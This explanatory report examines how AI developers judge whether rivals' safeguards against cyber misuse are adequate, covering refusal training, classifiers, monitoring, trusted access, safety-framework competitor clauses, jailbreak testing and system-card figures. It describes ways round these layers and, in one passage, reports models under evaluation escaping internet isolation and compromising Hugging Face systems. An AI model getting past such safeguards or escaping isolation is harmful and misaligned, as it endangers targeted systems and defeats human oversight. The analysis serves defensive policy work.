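# How AI developers judge whether a rival's defences against cyber misuse are adequate

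## What cyber safeguards are and why developers look at each other's

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that can write software, find security flaws in it and, increasingly, exploit those flaws. Cyber safeguards are measures meant to stop customers from using the models for cyberattacks, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or closing a customer's account. If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can take it to another, so how well each developer protects the public depends partly on its rivals. Several developers say in their safety frameworks (published policies that link dangerous abilities to the safeguards they require) that a rival's conduct may affect what they require of themselves.

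Attackers move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for help with malware and phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious files). They also asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Google's investigators looked into Xanthorox, an underground toolkit that its sellers advertised as their own private AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the toolkit ran on several companies' commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

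A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes closest to showing what happens after a refusal. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert propaganda campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. This was an influence operation, not a hack, but someone who is refused help with a hack could also go ahead without the model.

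A rival's safeguards matter in proportion to what its model can do, because a model that cannot find a serious flaw gives an attacker little help even if it has no safeguards. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, is therefore too strong if taken literally: "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". With the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to leave most other vulnerability-finding open because defenders need it. What Anthropic blocks therefore depends on what competitors have released.

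Developers also have a more direct interest in each other's safeguards, because they are targets too. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rivals sometimes tighten their safeguards together. After OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, each began adding safeguards to stop its models from helping develop new attacks on that encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

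Whether a rival's defences against misuse are adequate is a question only about misuse by customers. Theft of a model is a separate and serious problem of the developer's own computer security, because a thief who copies the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it can do, can run it without the developer's monitoring or account controls. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts both companies at or below the third of five security levels that the RAND Corporation has defined. A model can also attack systems without any customer asking it to. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* recounts an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models under internal evaluation got round their isolation from the internet and compromised systems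 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can do badly on either count and still have sound safeguards against misuse by its customers.

### The layers a harmful request meets

Developers use several layers of safeguards because they assume each will sometimes fail. The first is trained refusal. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes the aim as training models to decline requests that would clearly enable abuse while still helping with education and defence. Anyone with an account can observe this layer by sending the model requests and reading its responses.

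The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A classifier that reads requests can act before the model starts to answer. Classifiers can also reroute requests instead of blocking them. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, they sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* told developers that the request logs would show which model had answered. An outsider can therefore see a reroute, which is more than most safeguards reveal, but can't see the threshold at which the classifier acts. The developer can also change that threshold at any time, so an outside test describes the safeguards only as they stood on the day of the test.

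Account monitoring is slower but covers more activity. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, researchers mostly at the security firm Irregular, point out that requests that each contribute little to an attack can add up to a dangerous capability, which judging requests one by one will miss. Monitoring a customer's whole activity is meant to catch this. At OpenAI, automated systems and human reviewers share the work, and their response depends partly on how severe the abuse is and whether the user has done it before. Outsiders see almost none of this. A tester may learn that the developer has closed the tester's own account, and the public may read a report about bans, but the developer writes that report and chooses its cases. A short test may also end before any reviewer has looked at it, in which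 case the result leaves out a layer of defence that a real attacker, working for weeks, would have to get past.

The last layer limits who gets the strongest features. Under trusted access, a developer loosens its safeguards for users it has vetted, typically professional security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Default limit on users |
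|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | 25 |

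Anthropic prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier, and it generally keeps members' data so that it can monitor for misuse. The entry rules are public, but outsiders can't see how carefully the company checks applicants, and only approved members can find out what a tier unlocks. One model can therefore have four different sets of safeguards, including the one for ordinary customers, and someone who tests one set learns little about the other three.

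### Why a stricter filter has a price

Cyber misuse is harder to guard against than most other kinds because attackers and defenders do much of the same work, which makes many of the requests and skills involved dual use. Few customers have an honest reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but every company that runs software has a reason to ask where that software is weak. Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for the "OWASP Top 10", a standard list of serious weaknesses in web applications. This is routine maintenance when the company that owns the code asks for it, but it may be the first step of a break-in if the user has stolen the code. A developer can't distinguish the two cases from the wording of the request, or by asking the user's purpose, since a malicious user can lie.

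The benefits and harms also fall differently. Linder and colleagues argue that defensive value builds up across a great many ordinary users, while a small fraction of attacks, often by capable groups, does most of the damage. They would have developers ignore stated intent and judge the technical content of a request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
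- how much expertise the answer displays
- how far it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

They offer this as a way to organise expert judgement and do not claim that it measures anything objectively. Two developers could apply it honestly and draw the line in different places.

No developer claims to have escaped the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing defensive work. OpenAI says that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which the large developers share information on safety, tells firms to weigh the benefits to defenders in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four classes. It blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware. Until it can better limit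 access to people it trusts, it also blocks high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, although security professionals do this every day. It intends to allow low-risk dual use in general, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, but still blocks a large fraction of it. Benign work, such as fixing a known flaw, should pass. Anthropic calls the blocked share of benign and low-risk requests a "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

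This makes a rival's behaviour harder to interpret. If a competitor's model helps with a dual-use request, its safeguards may have failed, or the competitor may have decided to allow that kind of work. A model may also refuse harmless questions because its developer is cautious or because its classifier is crude, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### What misuse looks like in practice

The most detailed public record of real misuse comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and obtained 13,873 observations.

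Most of these users wanted help with preparation. The most common purpose was writing malware, which accounted for 560 accounts, or 67 per cent. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in a network after breaking in. Four in five misused Claude Code, the version of Claude that works as a programming agent and can run commands itself.

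Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on points for the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added the points rather than multiplying them so that a case with no known victim would still register. The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack would succeed. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Use of the model also shifted towards later stages of an attack. Account discovery, the search for valid user accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

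The 54 accounts that used lateral movement averaged 56.4 on the risk scale, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished dangerous users as well. Anthropic lists lateral movement as high-risk dual use because authorised testers do it too, so a filter has to be strictest at a point where professionals most need it to let them through. The number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of risk. One espionage group, which Anthropic exposed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. A developer that checks whether a rival's model refuses to write malware is testing for the most common misuse, but the check would reveal much less about defences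 against an operation like this group's.

Guru and colleagues picked these accounts from a larger number of bans because the records were detailed enough to analyse, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use, but a sample chosen for its detail cannot establish it. The study also doesn't cover people whom Anthropic failed to catch or, more awkwardly for a developer trying to judge a rival, what the 832 did on other companies' models after Anthropic had banned them.

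### Ways past the safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber, though testers differ on how many requests count as "most". A narrow bypass unlocks only a few kinds of request. Anthropic says breadth matters because a broad technique lets an attacker go after many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. The difference can have large consequences. In the dispute that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from the public for a time, the company described the flaw as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes this description but notes that the severity remains contested. The Frontier Model Forum has since released Version 1.0 of a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which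 is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system as someone trying to misuse it would. OpenAI has outside experts try to get past all its defences together, since a request that gets past one layer may still fail at the next.

An open-weight model may have no safeguard beyond its trained refusals. The developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, where the developer cannot close accounts or screen requests with a classifier. Users can also remove the refusals with further training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight models, stresses that developers cannot take a model back once they release it. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an estimate from the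 International AI Safety Report that the abilities of open-weight models trail those of the best closed models by less than a year. If that holds, even flawless safeguards at every closed developer would keep a given ability from attackers for only months, and much of their value depends on what defenders manage to repair in that time.

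## Deciding what adequate means

Calling a rival's safeguards "adequate" means little until the developer judging them has specified which attackers they must stop, which capability they must keep from those attackers, how strong the evidence must be, and what decision depends on the answer. Suppose a rival's classifiers stop small criminal gangs, but a state intelligence service gets past them within a month. Two developers could agree on these facts and still reach different verdicts because they have different attackers in mind.

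Developers usually choose which attackers to defend against based on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry plan for stronger attackers as models become more capable. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should protect against individuals and fairly small teams. If it could replace the rare specialists who can design new ones, the developer should plan for a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Once models can automate the work of top research teams, the attackers include groups backed by the most powerful states.

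For cyber, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It has "Critical" capability if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework is about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rival's safeguards could let through a lot of ordinary fraud without creating a risk of that size.

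How much evidence a developer needs about a rival's safeguards depends on the decision it is making. If it loosens its own filters because it wrongly thinks the rival is lax, it may put the public at risk. If it copies a safeguard that turns out to be no better than its own, it has mostly wasted money. The same outside test might therefore justify copying the safeguard but not loosening the filters. Developers are also likely to make the more dangerous mistake. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), raises the concern that companies will overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

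### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, which here is a world where rivals' models are already available. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose attackers using rivals' models would carry out 100 serious intrusions a year, and that this would rise to 103 if a new model were also available. The new model's marginal risk is 3 intrusions a year, and the absolute risk is 103. If the baseline were the world of 2023, the same model with the same safeguards might add 70 intrusions, because attackers would have had nothing comparable to use.

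Williams and colleagues regard marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, because the absolute chance of a rare catastrophe is hard to quantify, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline. They find this unusual in other industries and doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

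OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed baseline to decide which capabilities are dangerous. OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if people could not cause it with existing tools, and gives the tools of 2021 as its example. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on what a team could do with the model that would otherwise take a world-leading specialist. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release changes neither baseline. It matters only when the companies decide how much protection a dangerous capability requires, and the baseline for that decision can change with every launch.

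### OpenAI's permission to adjust

OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another frontier developer has a system with High or Critical capability but has not put in place safeguards "comparable" to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that capability area, but it must first "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It therefore has to establish both that the rival's model has reached that level of capability and that its safeguards fall short, rather than forecast that a rival will soon be careless.

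Both are hard to confirm from outside. Williams and colleagues point to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. If a company with full access to its own model could not settle that question before release, a competitor that can only buy access will struggle to answer it rigorously.

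The word "comparable" is also ambiguous, because safeguards can be compared layer by layer or by how much harm they prevent. For its own models, OpenAI groups safeguards against malicious users by the claim they support: that users cannot get the harmful help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. A rival with weaker refusals than OpenAI might prevent just as much harm by closing abusive accounts faster. Comparing the harm prevented makes more sense because preventing harm is the purpose of the safeguards, but it requires evidence about monitoring, the layer that outsiders see least.

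Once OpenAI has confirmed the scenario, it may adjust its safeguards only on three conditions:

1. It assesses that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI makes the first assessment itself, and the clause gives no figure for a meaningful increase in risk. Whether loosening safeguards can ever leave total risk unchanged is disputed. Outsiders can easily check the second condition. The third is the most demanding, because OpenAI has to know how strong the rival's safeguards are to keep its own stronger, and has to publish enough for others to check. If every developer followed this rule, a single careless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards towards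 its own level, but not all the way to it.

Elsewhere, the framework lets OpenAI consider a rival's safeguards on much weaker evidence. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the model's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models". The group does not have to confirm anything rigorously, and OpenAI does not have to announce how the comparison affected the decision. The framework doesn't state how much a rival's weak safeguards should count. OpenAI could therefore take them into account in a routine release decision without invoking the clause written for that purpose.

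This text may soon be replaced. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September the company rated a model Critical in cyber for the first time. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, links to the April 2025 release, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). The High and Critical ratings were still in use on 5 November, when OpenAI released a specialised model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained the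 company's safeguards from training to deployment on 18 November, but the company does not appear to have published a new framework by then, so the 2025 conditions still seem to apply.

The clause measures a rival against the safeguards OpenAI has committed to, but the 2025 framework specifies none for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra*, a launch announcement, has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so anyone comparing a rival's Critical model with OpenAI's commitments has to start there.

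### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this clause in October 2024 and kept the broader wording in the May 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues reproduce. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without "equivalent" measures, in a way that posed a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The clause did not require rigorous confirmation,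 and Anthropic did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

Anthropic removed the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Appendix A of version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic.

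| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors' progress | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
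| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about every one of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as its best efforts can establish it; delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a measure that reduces Anthropic's prioritised risks significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that measure | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

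The old clause let Anthropic do less when a rival's safeguards were weak, whereas two of the new scenarios oblige it to do more when rivals' safeguards are strong. If OpenAI cannot find out how good a rival's safeguards are, it cannot use its clause, so its own requirements don't change. The same lack of information releases Anthropic from the duty to delay, because the second scenario then doesn't apply. One secretive competitor is enough to rule that scenario out, since the evidence has to cover all of them. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also keeps the right to pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

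The third scenario is the easiest to apply because it needs evidence about only one measure at one company. The obstacle is that a developer can seldom tell what a safeguard costs a competitor. Constantin gives a rare figure for OpenAI's new monitoring, about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Without such figures, Anthropic can estimate its own cost of building a measure but not whether the competitor paid more or less.

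Weak rivals can still affect Anthropic's decisions, but through its Risk Reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, the report must cover:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
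- the benefits of going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the report. These rules involve more people in the decision than the old clause did. However, Anthropic only has to report what it knows about competitors, a much weaker requirement than the rigorous confirmation OpenAI requires, and it does not have to stay more protective than the rival it cites.

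Critics regard the rewrite as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't justify accepting thin evidence about how weak those protections are.

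### How little of this covers cyber

The threshold table in Anthropic's policy has rows for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber. Both scenarios that can oblige Anthropic to delay depend on "highly capable" models. However good a model is at breaking into computers, it counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. To do that, it must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have roughly doubled for reasons that probably include automation.

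The policy could cover cyberattacks in other ways. At the automated-research threshold, the recommended standard covers catastrophic harm by any user, which could include a cyberattack. Risk Reports may also analyse threats beyond those in the table. The third scenario refers to Anthropic's "prioritised risks" without listing them, so these could arguably include cyberattacks. But releasing a model that was much better at hacking and no better at anything in the table would not trigger the policy's requirement for an extra risk analysis between reports.

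Later revisions have not filled the gap. The list of policy changes in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has headings for automated research, new biological and chemical weapons, report dates, redactions and governance. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest, but it was the fifth since February and another could follow at short notice. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a living document on its page of past versions. The company does compare itself with competitors in cyber when it decides what to block on Claude Fable 5. That comparison affects customers every day, but it is not part of either scenario that could force a delay.

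### Where the other companies make the comparison

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly took competitors' models into account. The table gives the other four companies' wording at that time.

| Company and date of framework | Wording | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Some measures lose social value "if not broadly applied"; security levels may change if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Mainly protection against theft of the model |
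| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model" | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model crosses the threshold |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Cyber threshold requires material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Whether the model crosses the threshold |

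Google DeepMind had been more explicit in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon may conclude that its own model adds too little to cross its framework's threshold for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, would class such a model as High and then consider whether it could relax the safeguards. The passages quoted from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't mention checking how good the rival's safeguards are. That matters here too, because a capability that a rival's classifiers reliably block is not really available to an attacker.

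### A test borrowed from biology

The most precise standard in any of these documents is in Anthropic's recommendations on known chemical and biological weapons. A developer should either restrict the model's behaviour or detect and act on violations quickly, and should make a strong case that these measures are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The policy does not define "reliably" or "sustainably". On a natural reading, a jailbreak is reliable if it works on most of the requests an attacker needs, and sustainable if it keeps working after the developer starts patching it and banning accounts. A developer could therefore meet the standard even if researchers occasionally find a jailbreak.

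Part of this carries over well to cyber. An attacker who wants a model to run an intrusion from start to finish needs its help at one stage after another, as the espionage group in Anthropic's study of banned accounts did, so a jailbreak that fails half the time or stops working within two days is a serious handicap. But an attacker may need only one successful conversation to get an exploit, and closing the account afterwards does not take it back. For requests of that kind, the test would have to measure whether an attacker can get through even once with reasonable effort. It should be less strict for exploits for software that everyone will patch within a week than for those that target equipment operators rarely update.

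The same goes for "quickly". A monitoring team that takes three days to notice abuse may be fast enough to interrupt a weapons project that lasts months, but too slow to stop a break-in to a company's network that is over in an afternoon.

Anthropic's wording also mentions only jailbreaking, but developers increasingly limit the strongest cyber abilities to vetted customers, an arrangement known as trusted access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only in this way. According to CNA, OpenAI reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. An attacker might find it easier to pose as a security firm, or to steal a vetted customer's account, than to jailbreak the public model. A cyber version of the test would have to count impersonation and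 account theft as circumvention.

A standard for adequate defences would also need to limit how much legitimate work a developer may block. Otherwise, a model that refused every request related to computer security would pass.

Finally, someone has to show that the defences are hard to circumvent, and Anthropic's best public evidence of this is about biology. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the company's goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The result may show that Anthropic can find weaknesses in those classifiers without waiting for outsiders, but a competitor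 can't infer from it how long Anthropic's cyber classifiers would resist attack.

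## Reading what a rival publishes about its model and its safeguards

A developer that has chosen a standard can start applying it without using the rival's model. Most large developers publish a system card with each major release, describing how they tested the model and what protections they added. Some also publish reports on the misuse they have caught. Reading these documents takes little effort, and it may be enough for the comparison if the model has little cyber capability.

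### Whether the model is capable enough to matter

The companies' own cyber thresholds are the obvious place to start. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum set out its members' thresholds side by side, as they were worded that January.

| Company | Attacker specified | Ability that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
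| Anthropic | None | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | None | Breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish; exploiting critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them; or causing widespread economic damage through scams |
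| Microsoft, "High" | Low to medium skill | Meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Low skill, or expert and well resourced | For the unskilled, exploiting major vulnerabilities; for experts, new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI, "High" | None | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
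| OpenAI, "Critical" | None | Unaided exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

xAI is not among the six, and Anthropic's entry went out of date when the company rewrote its policy later that month.

The Forum finds that most of these thresholds concern models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Companies require the model's help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum accepts that each developer has to judge what those words mean. The companies don't agree on what counts as a well-protected target either. A reader who doesn't know how a rival applied these terms learns little about its model from an announcement that it fell short of the threshold.

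The test results behind such an announcement are more informative, but they are hard to compare. Developers give their models different tools and prompts, and a model may have seen the answers in training. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cyber, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI suspects that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered.

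OpenAI's other evidence on Astra is harder to dismiss. The company's experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it for safety without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. The kernel attack took at most 12 hours.

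The security firm Irregular's results were more mixed. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, a competitor could read the same card and dispute the rating, though it could hardly argue that Astra's safeguards don't matter.

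Two companies' results are easier to compare when both models take the same test. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same simulated network attack on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This gap cannot come from the companies choosing different benchmarks.

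The difference between the two models' results could still be due to chance. If the models were equally capable and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, luck would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The Forum also points out that these simulated networks lack defenders, so a completed run does not show that the model could break into a company whose security team was watching. Neither caveat affects the decision at this stage, because both models completed the attack more than once, which is enough to make their safeguards worth examining.

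### What the system cards show about the safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on several layers of safeguards, and their cards cover products with different protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A capability score for the underlying model may therefore overstate what Fable's customers can get from it, and a block rate means little unless the developer specifies which form it tested.

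Accounts of Anthropic's earlier models give more detail on some of the layers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that classifiers on Fable 5 block prohibited activities including data theft, evading a victim's defences and running the servers attackers use to control hacked machines. An outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card's cyber chapter, *Section 3*, describes access limited to vetted partners and classifiers known as probes, which read the model's internal activity instead of its words.

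| Developer and model | Layers named | Cyber figures | Test set | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Trained refusals, classifiers (some reading internal activity), account enforcement, trusted access | Model alone refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts; monitor's detection rate not examined | Jailbreak prompts that other AI models wrote | OpenAI and four private firms |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same main layers | Monitor caught 80.6% of harmful cases | Difficult cases from real traffic and investigations, plus synthetic ones | OpenAI, four private firms and the UK AI Security Institute |
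| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Additional safeguards on Fable 5.1; classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Google | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| xAI | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

"Not examined" marks a gap in the comparison. It is not a finding that the company disclosed nothing.

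The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on the test set. Its model card reports cyber safety scores of 0.998 on synthetic data and 0.981 on data from real use, where 1 is perfect. The misuse monitor, which combines a fast classifier with a slower model that reasons about the content, caught 80.6 per cent of a set of difficult cases. On the jailbreak prompts in the later Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol on its own refused only 59 per cent. All four figures can be correct, but a developer inclined to think badly of its competitor could compare the last one with its own score on easy requests.

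OpenAI measured the 80.6 per cent on a test set filled with borderline and plausibly high-risk conversations, and an attacker who gets past the monitor still faces the other layers, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of real attacks succeed. It also doesn't measure how often the monitor interrupts honest work. The corresponding figure for biology was 94.8 per cent, which fits the view that harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones in cyber than in biology, although the biology test cases may have been easier.

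Astra's improvement from 59 to 91.5 per cent also needs to be read with care. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise familiar attacks. The test excluded the classifiers, so the 91.5 per cent figure covers only one layer of the safeguards.

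OpenAI reports one test of its layers of safeguards working together. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of cyber skills, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0 per cent. After further fixes the success rate fell to zero, but that result applies only to the attack the fixes were made to stop.

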